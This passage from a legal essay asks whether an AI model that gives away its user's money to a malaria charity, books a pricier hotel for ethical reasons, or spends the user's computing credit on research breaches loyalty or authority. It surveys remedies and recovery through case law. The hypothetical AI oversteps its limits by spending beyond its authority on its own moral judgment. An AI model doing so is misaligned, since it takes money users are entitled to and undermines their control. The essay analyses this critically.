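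On one reading of US trust law, a trustee may use ESG investing only if they reasonably conclude that it will improve the beneficiary's risk-adjusted return and have no other motive. Under the sole interest rule, a trustee with mixed motives breaches the duty of loyalty even if the investment performs well. The trust's founder can authorise investing for collateral benefits, and a charity can invest for such benefits if they fall within its purposes.

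Their distinction fits the tilted choice closely. An assistant may pay more for a hotel with well-paid staff because such hotels tend to be cleaner and better run, but booking the same room for the staff's sake is disloyal.

### Spence v. American Airlines

A US court recently applied this reasoning to American Airlines' retirement plans, which held about $26 billion. Bryan Spence, a pilot, sued the airline and its employee benefits committee on behalf of the plans' members. BlackRock, the plans' largest investment manager, managed around $11 billion of the money, largely in index funds. An index fund must hold whatever is in its index, so BlackRock couldn't sell shares in companies whose policies it disliked. But it could vote those shares, and Spence alleged that it voted them for environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals at the members' expense.

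His main example was the election of Exxon's board in May 2021. Engine No. 1, a small activist fund that wanted Exxon to explore cleaner energy, put up its own candidates. Three of them won, and none would have won without BlackRock's votes. Exxon's share price fell, though it soon recovered.

Spence sued under ERISA, the federal statute on workplace pensions, which requires fiduciaries to act "solely" in members' interests. Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas issued a split decision in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025). He rejected the claim of imprudence because prudence depends on what comparable fiduciaries do, and the airline's monitoring was at least as thorough as theirs. Spence couldn't name a comparable fiduciary that had dismissed BlackRock over the Exxon vote in the belief that members' finances required it.

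The duty of loyalty, by contrast, does not depend on what other fiduciaries do. O'Connor asked why the defendants had acted as they did, and the evidence was bad for them. BlackRock owned more than 5% of the airline's shares and about $400 million of its debt. One manager handled the airline's corporate relationship with BlackRock and also supervised BlackRock's work for the plans. BlackRock never sent the quarterly statements about its voting that it was required to send, and this manager falsely testified that he had received them. Another executive had written approvingly that the two companies shared a theme of climate change and sustainability. Nobody asked BlackRock to show that its votes made financial sense.

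O'Connor accepted that BlackRock had charged the plans lower fees and earned returns at least comparable to the alternatives, but held that this did not make up for the disloyalty. He wrote that ERISA doesn't let a fiduciary pursue a non-financial interest "no matter how noble it might view the aim".

That sentence is a less direct answer to the altruist than it looks, because the airline's motives were partly selfish. It wanted to stay on good terms with a big shareholder and lender. O'Connor left open whether it had been serving BlackRock's demands, its own corporate goals or both. A case about a fiduciary with nothing to gain would have been a better test. The ruling also comes from a single trial judge applying a pensions statute, so it would guide a court dealing with an AI assistant only by analogy. Bloomberg Government's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits*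 quotes a pensions lawyer, Joshua Lichtenstein, who finds the decision "very troubling" for large plans. He points out that many plans are exposed if working with a manager that has made ESG-friendly statements is enough for liability.

The plan members won no money, though Law360's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc., et al* reports that Spence had asked for nearly 16 million dollars. In its *Final Judgment* of September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas found that he hadn't proved any actual loss to the plans, and it refused both damages and disgorgement. It issued a permanent injunction instead. The airline must not allow votes on the plans' behalf that pursue non-financial ends against the plan members' financial interest. It must put two independent members on the committee for five years and send plan members yearly certificates that the plans' managers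 pursue only financial goals. It may not use a manager that holds its debt, or 3% or more of its shares, unless the people who handle that corporate relationship stay out of running the plans.

On 10 February 2026, the judge denied the airline's request for reconsideration but clarified parts of the injunction. The law firm Willkie, in *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026), reports that he also awarded the plaintiff's lawyers about $4.6 million of the $7.9 million they had requested, and gave Spence nothing extra for bringing the case. The Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* listed no appeal by late August 2026, well after the usual 30-day deadline, so the judgment is probably final.

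A 2022 Labor Department regulation allowed pension fiduciaries to consider benefits to others when choosing between investments that would serve members equally well. According to Willkie, the department has announced plans to replace it.

### A banker who kept nothing

Gilberto Baschiera comes closer to pure altruism. He managed the bank in Forni di Sopra, a mountain village in north-eastern Italy. According to news reports from October 2018, he began taking money from wealthier customers' accounts in 2009 and giving it to people too poor to get a loan under the bank's rules. Over seven years he moved about 1 million euros. He kept none of it and expected the recipients to repay it so that he could return it, but some never did.

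Baschiera said he had always thought a bank should help people in need as well as protect savers. He accepted a two-year sentence in a plea bargain and avoided prison, but he lost his job and his house. His motive gave him no defence, and it's unclear whether it earned him any leniency, because according to the reports he avoided prison thanks to the short sentence and his clean record.

His case is more favourable than the unauthorised gift in one respect, because he meant the money as loans. The injured customers had little need to rely on a duty of loyalty. A bank normally owes its customers the balance of their accounts, so a customer whose money has gone only has to point out that he never authorised the withdrawal.

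### Authority or loyalty?

Some lawyers would apply that thought to the unauthorised gift without relying on the duty of loyalty. Agents have a separate duty to stay within the authority their principal gave them. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act lets an agent make gifts from the principal's property only if the power of attorney expressly allows it. An assistant told to pay the bills has no such permission, so it exceeds its authority by giving money to a charity, whatever its reason and even if it misread an invoice and paid the charity by accident.

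Matthew Conaglen's *Fiduciary Loyalty* (2010) offers a theory that supports a narrow duty of loyalty. Fiduciaries have many duties that aren't specifically about loyalty, such as taking care and following the terms of the trust. In Conaglen's view, the rules against conflicts and profits exist to protect those other duties by keeping fiduciaries away from temptations to break them. If that's right, a trustee who gives trust money to strangers, with no personal stake in it, has misapplied the money, and calling this disloyal as well adds nothing.

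A rule about authority is not enough to deal with the tilted choice, because the user allowed the assistant to book either hotel. If it had picked the expensive one for its quieter rooms, the user would have no complaint, and if it had missed the cheaper one, the complaint would be about carelessness. Only the reason for the choice makes it wrong in the way that concerns the user here, and the duty of loyalty is the part of the law that most obviously deals with reasons. In O'Connor's split decision, too, conduct that passed as careful enough was still disloyal because of the motive behind it.

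In such cases, however, trust and company lawyers can also rely on the rule that a person who holds a power must use it for the purpose for which it was given. Lawyers call a breach of this rule a "fraud on a power", although it doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose a father has power to divide a fund among his children, and he gives it all to one daughter because she has agreed to pass half to his friend. He breaches the rule even though his daughter is a permitted recipient, because he used the power to benefit his friend. In *Howard Smith v Ampol Petroleum* (1974), a company's directors issued new shares so that the existing majority would lose control. The court set the share issue aside, even though it accepted that the directors hadn't acted out of self-interest.

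By the same logic, the user gave the assistant the power to choose a hotel in order to get a suitable place to stay, and the assistant used that power to reward good employers. An English court might call that an improper purpose, while an American court would call it disloyalty. Either court would have to find out why the assistant picked that hotel, so the case would be about equally hard for the user to prove. The diverted effort case again depends on whether the paid usage belonged to the user. If it did, using it for strangers was outside the assistant's authority, whatever the motive. Otherwise, the user would need to show that somebody owed them loyalty.

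The classification matters because limits on authority apply to anyone who handles another person's money, including people who aren't fiduciaries. A user could therefore object to the malaria donation even if neither the assistant nor its provider owes a duty of loyalty. An objection to the hotel depends far more on whether one of them owes that duty. The classification can also affect what a claimant recovers.

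The narrow view may be incomplete. Galoob and Leib argue in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* that loyalty depends partly on how fiduciaries deliberate and how firm their commitment is. An assistant might compare its user's interests with everyone else's before each payment and find each time that paying the user's bill happens to do the most good. It would never exceed its authority or lose the user any money. On Galoob and Leib's account, its commitment may still be too weak to count as loyal, because it would divert the money as soon as the comparison favored someone else. A court would have little to remedy until the assistant did so, but a user might well want to know about the risk beforehand.

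### When the law puts others first

The duty of loyalty has never required an agent to do whatever helps the principal. An agent has to follow only *lawful* instructions, and Megarry allowed trustees to act dishonourably but not criminally. An agent who defrauds a third party for the principal is personally liable to the victim and can't use the principal's instructions as a defence. So an assistant that refuses to invent a medical emergency to get its user a refund isn't being disloyal. The exception for unlawful instructions lets it refuse to lie, but not compensate the hotel out of the user's account.

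Serious danger to other people can require more than refusal. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim or telling the police, even though it breaks the patient's confidence. The American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but don't require it.

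In *Tarasoff*, the danger came from the patient himself and threatened a particular person, and the therapist could address it with a warning. The court didn't suggest that therapists should spend their patients' money on the many people whose lives are in danger from other causes. An impartialist who argues that if a stranger's life outweighs a patient's confidentiality, it should surely outweigh $1,000, would go further than the court did.

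The law sometimes excuses people who use another's property in an emergency, such as a sailor who ties up at a private dock in a storm. Courts have been careful not to extend this defence, called necessity, to chronic need. In *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971), homeless families who had moved into empty council houses pleaded necessity. The Court of Appeal sympathised but ruled against them, and Lord Denning warned that necessity "would open a door which no man could shut". Malaria is also a chronic need, which makes it much closer to homelessness than to a storm.

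*Pernicious Loyalty* gives another reason to keep such exceptions narrow. Fiduciaries often have broad discretion that is hard to monitor, and the duty of loyalty is partly a response to the risk that they will abuse it. A fiduciary who may also decide *when* to be loyal has one more discretion to abuse. An honest assistant might use it only to save lives, but the user could not easily tell that assistant from one that used a good motive as an excuse for disloyalty, or whose provider did.

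The simplest way for an agent to put others first is to get the principal's consent. For that consent to be valid under the *Restatement*, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must also cover a particular transaction, or a specified type of transaction that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the agent's work. A user could tell an assistant to give 1% of every hotel bill to charity, or to pay up to $20 a night more for hotels that treat their staff well. A line in the terms of service that the assistant "may consider social impact" would probably not meet those conditions, because a user who read it couldn't tell that it might cost them $120 on a single booking.

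## What could the user recover from a human agent who did the same?

A human agent who gave away a client's money without that kind of consent would probably have to pay most of it back. The amount depends on the remedy, because courts base some remedies on the client's loss and others on the agent's gain.

Suppose the user pays a human agent $300 a month to handle bills and travel. She can use the user's bank account and card, and also a computing account that the user tops up in advance. In one month she sends $1,000 to a malaria charity, books a hotel for $420 when one for $300 would have suited the user equally well, and spends $60 of the computing credit on public health research. She keeps nothing for herself. Before interest, the remedies come to roughly this:

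| Remedy | What it measures | Unauthorised gift | Tilted choice | Diverted effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Payments the agent can't justify | $1,000 | $120, possibly less | $60 |
| Equitable compensation | The user's loss | $1,000, plus any knock-on losses | $120 | $60 or more if the user needed the credit; disputed if it would have lapsed |
| Disgorgement | The agent's gain | $0 | $0 | $0, or up to $60 if free computing counts as a gain |
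| Forfeiture of fees | The agent's pay | Up to $300 | Up to $300 | Up to $300 |

The user couldn't collect everything listed in a column, because an account and compensation would recover the same money, and the agent has only one month's pay to forfeit.

### Taking an account

A principal seeking an account starts by requesting records. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires agents to keep records of the money and property they receive or pay out for the principal, and to show the principal those records. Some statutes add a deadline. Maine law gives agents under a power of attorney 30 days to answer such a request, and another 30 if they explain in writing why they need more time.

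Suppose the records show that the bank account held $4,000 at the start of the month, that $1,450 went on bills and $1,000 to the charity, and that $1,550 is left. The agent has to justify each payment. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an agent has actual authority for an act if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to her, that the principal wants her to do it. A request to pay bills gives her no reason to believe the principal wants her to make a donation, so the court strikes the donation out of the account. Lawyers call this "falsifying" the account, even if nobody lied. Without the donation, the balance should be $2,550, so the agent has to put in the missing $1,000 herself.

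This favors the user, who only has to point to the payment. The agent then has to explain it, and if her records are poor, courts tend to resolve doubts against her.

The hotel is harder to deal with this way, because the user did authorise a hotel. The user would first have to persuade the court that the agent used her power to choose one for an improper purpose. Even if the court then struck out the $420, the user stayed in the room and would have to give credit for its value. The agent could argue that the room was worth its market price of $420, which would leave her nothing to repay. The user would answer that it was worth no more to them than the $300 room.

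### Equitable compensation

Equitable compensation avoids that argument because it measures how much better off the user would be if the agent had done her job. A loyal agent choosing between two equally good hotels would have booked the cheaper one, so the user has lost $120. If the more expensive hotel included a breakfast that saved the user $15, the loss is $105.

English courts settled on this approach in two cases about mortgage lending. In *Target Holdings v Redferns* (1996), a finance company sent its solicitors about £1.5 million to lend on a property. They released most of it before the borrower had signed the mortgage, though the paperwork was in order within days. The borrower later defaulted, and the property, which a valuer had put at £2 million, sold for £500,000. The lender wanted the solicitors to replace the money they had paid out too early. The House of Lords refused to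 order this without a trial, because the lender might have lost the same money even if the solicitors had waited.

The UK Supreme Court's *AIB Group v Mark Redler & Co* (2014) confirmed the rule. A bank lent a couple £3.3 million on condition that its mortgage on their home ranked first. Its solicitors misunderstood a figure from Barclays, the existing lender, and left about £309,000 of the old debt unpaid. The couple defaulted and the home sold for £1.2 million. The bank claimed about £2.5 million, arguing that the solicitors should never have released any of the loan. It got £273,777, the extra amount it would have recovered with a first-ranking mortgage. It would have lost the rest anyway because it had lent too much on that house.

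Many trust lawyers dislike this because they think a trustee who pays out money without permission simply owes it back, whatever would have happened otherwise. Edelman (2015), in *An English Misturning with Equitable Compensation*, argues that a trustee's liability historically came from the account, and that it's a mistake to reduce it to loss and causation. Penner (2016), in *Falsifying the Trust Account and Compensatory Equitable Compensation*, calls *AIB* "frail authority" for denying beneficiaries the right to strike out a payment when a trustee has misapplied property. Lord Toulson, one of the judges in *AIB*, replied to critics that most of them agreed the *Target* solicitors should escape liability, but could reach that result only through what he called a fairy tale, in which the solicitors had put the money back and then paid it out again properly.

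For the malaria donation, the two sides reach the same figure. If the agent had stuck to paying the bills, the $1,000 would still be in the account. The agent is liable even if the user would have wasted the money. Lord Toulson recalled an old judicial example of a man who steals a purse in Pall Mall and still has to pay, even though he says another robber would have taken it in the next street.

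The agent would be in a stronger position if the user gave $1,000 to the same charity every December and skipped this year's gift because the agent had already made it. On the *AIB* approach, the user would then have lost nothing. On the critics' approach, the user could still strike out the payment, but a court would probably treat the saved donation as a benefit to set against it.

Compensation can also exceed $1,000. If the gift caused a rent payment to bounce and the bank charged $35, the user could claim $1,035. The loss must result directly from the breach, but the agent generally needn't have been able to foresee it. Courts also base compensation on what the property she gave away is worth at the date of the trial. If she had donated ten of the user's shares at $100 each and they had risen to $150 by the trial, she would owe $1,500.

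### Disgorgement

Disgorgement takes away what a fiduciary gained, even if the beneficiary lost nothing. It is the remedy lawyers most associate with loyalty. The leading case is *Regal (Hastings) v Gulliver*, which the House of Lords decided in 1942. Regal owned a cinema and wanted to lease two more through a subsidiary. The landlord insisted that the subsidiary have £5,000 of capital, but Regal could afford only £2,000. Its directors helped fill the gap by buying shares in the subsidiary themselves, and soon sold them at a profit. The court made them hand over the profit, even though they had acted honestly and Regal couldn't have bought those shares itself.

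The chairman, Gulliver, had no profit to hand over, because he had found other people to buy 500 of the shares and the profit on those went to the buyers.

Like Gulliver, the agent who gives away her user's money gains nothing from the donation. The extra $120 went to the hotel, so disgorgement would bring the user nothing in either case. With the computing credit, the user could argue that the agent gained by saving the $60 she would otherwise have had to spend on her research. But if the agent would never have paid for the research herself, it's hard to say that she saved anything.

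Courts strictly require fiduciaries who profit from a breach to give up the profit, even if they acted honestly, as in *Boardman v Phipps*. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (2025), defendants who had diverted a business opportunity from the firms they worked for asked the UK Supreme Court to let fiduciaries keep any profit they could have made without a breach. All seven judges refused. According to LawTeacher, the profits came to $179 million, and the defendants kept a quarter for their work and skill.

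Lord Briggs, who gave the main judgment in *Rukhadze*, explained that the rule exists to deter fiduciaries from giving in to the temptation to benefit themselves. The threat of losing a profit won't deter an agent who is tempted to save children from malaria, because she never wanted a profit.

But if she did make a profit, she can't avoid liability by giving it away. In the UK Supreme Court's *Stevens v Hotel Portfolio II* (2025), company director Andrew Ruhan secretly bought three London hotels from his own company at market price. He resold them, made about £102 million, and put the money into failing ventures. He still owed the company all of it, because in law the profit had belonged to the company from the moment he received it. So if the hotel paid the agent a $40 commission and she passed it on to the charity, she would owe the user $40.

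Lord Leggatt, who agreed with the result in *Rukhadze* for his own reasons, described the rule in a way that fits the altruist better. In his view, a fiduciary must not use the principal's property, information or opportunities for their own benefit or for any unauthorised purpose. A fiduciary who does so must either make good the loss or hand over the profit. The donation clearly breaks that rule, but the user would still have to claim a loss because the agent made no profit.

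### Forfeiture of fees

The agent did receive $300 in pay, and a court can take away some or all of it. In *Burrow v. Arce* (1999), the Texas Supreme Court held that lawyers who breach their fiduciary duty may have to give up part or all of their fee even if the client suffered no actual damages. The lawyers had represented 126 people after a chemical plant explosion. According to LexPlug's *Burrow v. Arce*, the settlement was about $190 million and the fee was more than $60 million. Forty-nine of the clients later sued the lawyers.

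The reasoning is that a client who pays for loyal service and gets disloyal service hasn't received what they paid for. But forfeiture isn't automatic. The breach must be clear and serious, and the judge decides the amount based partly on how deliberate the breach was and whether it affected the value of the work. Many Texas trial courts have also kept requiring clients to prove damages despite the ruling.

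A judge might make the agent forfeit the whole $300 for a secret gift of more than three times that amount. For the hotel alone, a smaller deduction seems more likely, since the agent also paid the bills and found a suitable room. The judge has discretion, so a good motive could matter. English courts have sometimes let honest agents keep their pay, as in *Hippisley v Knee Brothers* (1905). The auctioneers in that case received a discount on advertising but charged their client the full price, honestly believing that trade custom allowed it. They had to hand over the discount but kept their commission.

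The agent in this example honestly believes that she is doing good, which isn't the same as believing she has permission. If she hid the donation because she knew the user would object, she is unlikely to get the leniency the auctioneers received.

### Can the agent set off the good she did for the user?

Suppose that in the same month she persuaded the phone company to refund the user $400. She could not use the refund to reduce the $1,000 loss she caused to $600, because getting the refund was part of her job and the $400 belongs to the user anyway.

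A trustee who makes money for the trust through one breach and loses money through another generally must repay the whole loss, with no deduction for the gain. The UK Supreme Court examined this rule in *Stevens* after a man who had helped Ruhan argued that the company had lost nothing overall. It had gained £102 million through Ruhan's secret dealing and then lost the same sum when he spent it. Four of the five judges rejected this argument and held the helper liable for the loss. Lord Burrows dissented. According to the court's summary, he thought it artificial to divide up a single scheme that had left the company no worse off.

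The majority allowed an exception where refusing to offset the gain would be clearly inequitable, and put the burden of showing this on the person who wants the offset. In *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1980), a bank carelessly failed to stop a company it controlled as trustee from speculating in property. One project made a profit and the other made a disastrous loss. The judge let the bank offset the profit against the loss because both projects came from the same foolish policy. The agent's phone refund has no such connection with the malaria donation.

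A benefit that comes from the donation itself, however, could reduce what the agent owes. If the user claims the donation as a tax deduction and pays tax at 24%, they save $240, and the agent could ask the court to reduce her bill from $1,000 to $760. She might owe nothing, because claiming the deduction treats the gift as the user's own, and a court could find that the user had ratified it, or approved it after the event.

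### Stopping the agent

The user can dismiss the agent and cancel her access at any time, even if their contract says otherwise, although they might then owe her damages for ending it early. Trust beneficiaries usually have a harder time, since they often need a court to remove a trustee. Dismissal doesn't recover money already lost, but if the agent was making the user overpay by $120 on one hotel booking a month, it saves the user $1,440 a year.

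An injunction adds little once the agent has stopped working for the user, unless she still holds the user's passwords or data. It is more useful to people who can't easily leave, such as the pension plan members in *Spence*, who won an injunction but no damages.

### Suing without a loss

The user would clearly have standing to sue over the donation or the hotel, because both cost them money. Standing is harder to establish for the computing credit if it was about to expire and the user had no plans to use it.

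Traditionally, a breach of fiduciary duty was enough. Regal won although it had suffered no loss, and *Burrow* let clients seek the return of fees without proving damages. US federal courts have become stricter. The Constitution limits them to "Cases" and "Controversies", which the Supreme Court reads as requiring the plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury.

In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), two retired employees, James Thole and Sherry Smith, accused the managers of the bank's pension plan of losing about $750 million through disloyal and imprudent investing. The plan owed Thole $2,198.38 a month and Smith $42.26, and it had never missed a payment. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the nine justices, held that they had no standing because they would receive the same pensions whether they won or lost. The retirees compared themselves to trust beneficiaries, but he replied that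 what trust beneficiaries receive usually depends on how well the trustee manages the property. Muir (2020) writes in *Opinion analysis* that the majority saw the right to a fixed pension as largely contractual.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters, relied on trust law. According to the American Law Institute's summary of her opinion, she argued that the retirees had an interest in the plan's assets because their pensions came from those assets. She also argued that a breach of fiduciary duty was itself an injury, even if it caused no financial harm and did not increase the risk that the pensions would go unpaid.

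A year later, the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) extended this approach beyond pensions. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had wrongly flagged people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A jury awarded a class of 8,185 people about $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million. TransUnion had sent misleading reports to businesses about only 1,853 of them. The other 6,332 had false alerts in their files that no business saw during the period in question.

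Kavanaugh, again writing for a majority of five, held that the 6,332 people couldn't sue over the false alerts. Congress had given them a legal right, but a plaintiff also needs a concrete harm, meaning one closely related to a harm that courts have traditionally recognised. He compared the unsent alerts to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer.

In his dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas drew a distinction that resembles the philosophers' idea of a directed duty. He argued that, historically, people suing over a right of their own had only to show that the defendant had violated it, while those suing over a duty owed to the whole community also had to prove damage. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, had made a similar argument in a brief. The court's three liberal justices joined the dissent, although Thomas is one of its most conservative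 members.

One of them, Justice Elena Kagan, also wrote separately. The ABA Journal's *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision* reports that she still thought plaintiffs need a concrete injury, but counted a risk of harm as one. Howe's *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* (2021) reports that she expected her approach to differ from Thomas's only in highly unusual cases. The idle credit may be one of them. The agent violated the user's right, so Thomas would presumably let the user sue, but once the credit has lapsed there isn't even a risk of harm.

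Lower courts have left one way around these decisions, which is to claim the fiduciary's gains. In *Peters v. Aetna* (2021), a federal appeals court let a member of a health plan seek disgorgement although she couldn't show that she had lost money overall. *Packer v. Raging Capital* (2024) concerned a statute that makes large shareholders hand over profits from quick trades in their company's shares. A trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that after *TransUnion* the company had to show a concrete injury. Another appeals court revived it because its earlier decisions had treated such trading as a breach of a fiduciary's duty to the company. But courts don't accept every claim to a fiduciary's gains. In *Knudsen v. MetLife* (2024), employees said that their employer had kept $65 million in drug rebates that belonged to their health plan. They lost because their claim that they had paid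 more for their insurance as a result was too speculative.

In *Peters* and *Packer*, the defendants had allegedly made a profit that the plaintiffs could claim. The altruistic agent has made no profit, so a user with no loss can't easily sue her on that basis either.

*Thole* and *TransUnion* bind only federal courts, and Solove and Citron (2021) note in *Standing and Privacy Harms* that state courts are in a different position. A user with a $60 complaint about an agent would normally go to a state court, because federal courts hear ordinary state-law disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. A class action can reach federal court if the claims add up to more than $5 million, which would take over 83,000 clients at $60 each. A large firm whose agents all did this could therefore end up in federal court, where it could insist that every client show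 a concrete injury before collecting damages, even though few of them would find it worthwhile to sue alone.

### The idle computing credit

If the user later ran out of credit and had to buy more, they have lost at least $60 and can sue in any court. If the credit would have lapsed, an account and compensation may lead to different results. An account would restore $60 by striking out the agent's use of the credit, but on the *AIB* approach to compensation, the user would have been no better off if the agent had left the credit alone. Lord Toulson also warned that an award matching neither the claimant's loss nor the wrongdoer's gain would be penal.

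But English courts have long treated the use of property as having value, even if the owner wasn't using it. In *The Mediana* (1900), a ship damaged a harbour authority's lightship, and the authority recovered substantial damages even though it had replaced the lightship with a spare kept for emergencies. Lord Halsbury reasoned that someone who took a chair for a year would owe damages even if the owner rarely sat in it or had plenty of others. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court explained that such awards compensate the owner for losing the value of the right to control how others use the property. That reasoning would allow a claim of up to $60 for the idle credit without making the award penal. It would also help an American user in federal court, since taking over another person's property is one of the oldest grounds for a lawsuit. A judge might still doubt that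 prepaid credit is similar enough to physical property.

The user's claim is much weaker if they owned no credit and had only a right to service. Suppose the $300 bought up to 20 hours of the agent's time, the user needed 14, and the agent spent three of the remaining six on public health research. Like Thole, the user received everything they were due. They could complain only if the agent had agreed not to work for anyone else in those hours, and even then a federal court might dismiss the case. In *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), a federal appeals court held that a breach of contract that does no actual harm isn't enough for standing. Many state courts would hear the claim but probably award only nominal damages, often one dollar.

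## Can the money be taken back from those who received it?

If the agent can't repay the $1,000, the user may try to recover it from the malaria charity. The charity did nothing wrong and probably didn't know the agent was giving away someone else's money. But it gave nothing in return, so it has a weaker case for keeping the money than the hotel does.

### Following the money

Tracing means showing where misapplied property went and what people exchanged it for. Suppose the charity receives the $1,000 on Monday and spends it on bed nets on Friday. The user can trace the money into the charity's account and from there into the nets. But as Salmons explains in *Claims Against Third-Party Recipients of Trust Property* (2017), tracing doesn't give anyone a right to recover property, so the user still needs a claim.

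With a proprietary claim, the user asks for the traced property itself, such as money in an account or a stack of nets. This is especially useful if the charity is bankrupt, because the user gets the property ahead of its creditors. But the claim fails once nothing identifiable is left. A personal claim is for a sum of money, which the charity can pay out of any of its funds. The user can still have this claim after the original $1,000 is gone, but it gives them no priority over the other creditors.

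Tracing gets harder when the charity mixes the gift with its own money. Suppose its account held $3,000, the $1,000 gift brings the balance to $4,000, and the charity then spends $2,000. If the user and the charity share the spending in proportion, the user owns a quarter of what remains, or $500. Under an old banking rule known as *Clayton's Case*, the money that went in first comes out first, so the charity would have spent only its own money and the user's whole $1,000 would still be there.

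Both kinds of claim generally fail against someone who bought the property in good faith. In *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (House of Lords, 1991), Lord Templeman compared a thief who pays a dealer £20,000 for a car worth that much with a thief who gives a friend £20,000. The dealer can keep the money because he gave a car for it. Repaying the money would only put the friend back where he started, since he gave nothing in exchange.

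The company that sold the nets to the charity can therefore keep the money, and so can the hotel the agent favored. The hotel supplied a room at its usual price, and courts don't generally ask whether an honest seller gave good value.

### The Diplock litigation

The best-known attempt to recover misdirected money from charities concerned the estate of Caleb Diplock, a Sussex bachelor who died in March 1936. He left £527,936, and in his will he told his executors to give whatever remained after tax and other bequests to "charitable or benevolent" objects of their choice.

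Over the next two years or so, the executors paid more than £200,000 to 139 charities, according to MacGillivray and Houseman in *Legal Notes*. A 1941 press report, *Return Sought*, put the total at £262,906. The largest gift was £8,000, to St George's Hospital in London.

The gift failed because the will said "charitable or benevolent". English courts let people leave the choice of charities to their executors because charity has a legal definition. But this will also let the executors spend the money on benevolent purposes, which have no legal definition, so no court could identify what they were allowed to spend it on. Diplock's relatives in Australia learned of the flaw by luck, when a niece mentioned the fortune to an acquaintance at a Melbourne boarding house, who sent her to a solicitor. In *Chichester Diocesan Foundation v. Simpson and Ors* (1944), the House of Lords held the gift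 void, so the money belonged to the relatives. Lord Wright dissented, pointing out that the institutions that got the money were all charitable and that nobody doubted Diplock had meant to benefit charities.

The relatives brought 120 actions to get the money back. Mr Justice Wynn-Parry heard the first 19 in 1947 and gave them little. The executors had misunderstood the law rather than the facts, and English common law did not then allow recovery of money paid under that kind of mistake. As MacGillivray and Houseman report, he let the relatives trace money that a charity had kept in a separate account, but not money it had mixed with its own. He rejected some charities' argument that they had in effect bought the money by spending it on a building or equipment, as the executors had told them to.

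In 1948 the Court of Appeal gave the relatives much more. It let them trace money into mixed accounts and recognised a personal claim against each charity for what it had received. The personal claim carried no interest, and the relatives had to pursue the executors first, because the executors had made the mistake. The charities owed only what the relatives couldn't recover from them. Under the same rule, if the agent in the malaria donation could repay $700, the user could claim only $300 from the charity.

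The case went to the House of Lords again, as *Ministry of Health v Simpson; In re Diplock* (1951). Lord Simonds upheld the personal claim and held that a recipient who had honestly spent the money still had to repay it. He declined to say whether it would be improper for a charity to refuse to repay, because "opinions may well differ".

A user probably couldn't rely on this personal claim, because Lord Simonds tied it to dead people's estates. Salmons cites several later cases in which judges considered extending it to trusts, but describes it as still confined to estates. In *Relfo v Varsani* (2014), the Court of Appeal suggested that victims of a disloyal fiduciary might have a similar claim for "unjust enrichment", meaning a gain that the recipient has no good reason to keep. But the claimant would have won without it, and an earlier Court of Appeal decision had rejected the idea. Without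 such a claim, a trust beneficiary who can't find any traceable property must usually prove that the recipient knew enough about the breach to make keeping the money unconscionable.

### When the charity has already spent the money

*Lipkin Gorman* is a better precedent for the user. A solicitor named Cass stole more than £220,000 from his firm's bank account and gambled at the Playboy Club in London, which didn't know the money was stolen. The club won £174,745 from him overall, and at least £154,695 of that had come from the firm. Gambling contracts were void in English law at the time, so the club couldn't claim to have given anything of legal value for the money. The House of Lords ordered it to repay the £154,695.

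The user's position resembles the law firm's, because an agent with access to the user's account has misused that access. The firm didn't have to show that the club had done anything wrong. It also shouldn't matter much whether the agent was a fiduciary, or even a person, since the claim rests on whose money it was. If the agent had instead held the money in its own name as a trustee, the less generous trust rules would probably apply.

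*Lipkin Gorman* also established a defence in English law called change of position. Lord Goff held that a recipient who acted in good faith need not repay to the extent that its changed circumstances would make repayment unjust. One of his examples was an innocent person who receives stolen money and gives it to charity. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011) has a similar defence for recipients who had no notice of the claim.

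Suppose the charity has spent $600 of the donation on bed nets and has $400 left. If it bought extra nets because of the donation and has handed them out, it owes only the $400. But if it would have bought the same nets anyway, the donation saved it $600 of its own money, and it owes the full $1,000. Lord Goff stressed that spending the money isn't enough for the defence if the recipient would have spent as much in the ordinary course of things.

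If the extra nets are still in a warehouse and would sell for $450, the charity probably owes $850. Lord Templeman took this approach to a person who spends a gift of stolen money on a car and still has the car. If the charity bought the nets after the user had written to explain what happened, it owes $1,000, because it was no longer acting in good faith. It would also owe $1,000 if the agent had typed into the donation form that it was using its user's money without asking.

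A charity that pools its donations may struggle to show which nets it bought because of this one. Salmons describes a case in which Phil Collins's company had overpaid royalties to two musicians for six years. The judge couldn't link any particular purchase to the overpayments, but accepted that the musicians had lived more expensively because of them and excused them from repaying half. Other judges have been stricter. In England the defence is also unavailable against a proprietary claim, so a user who could trace the $600 into the nets in the warehouse could claim those nets even if losing them left the charity worse off.

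### Effective Ventures and FTX

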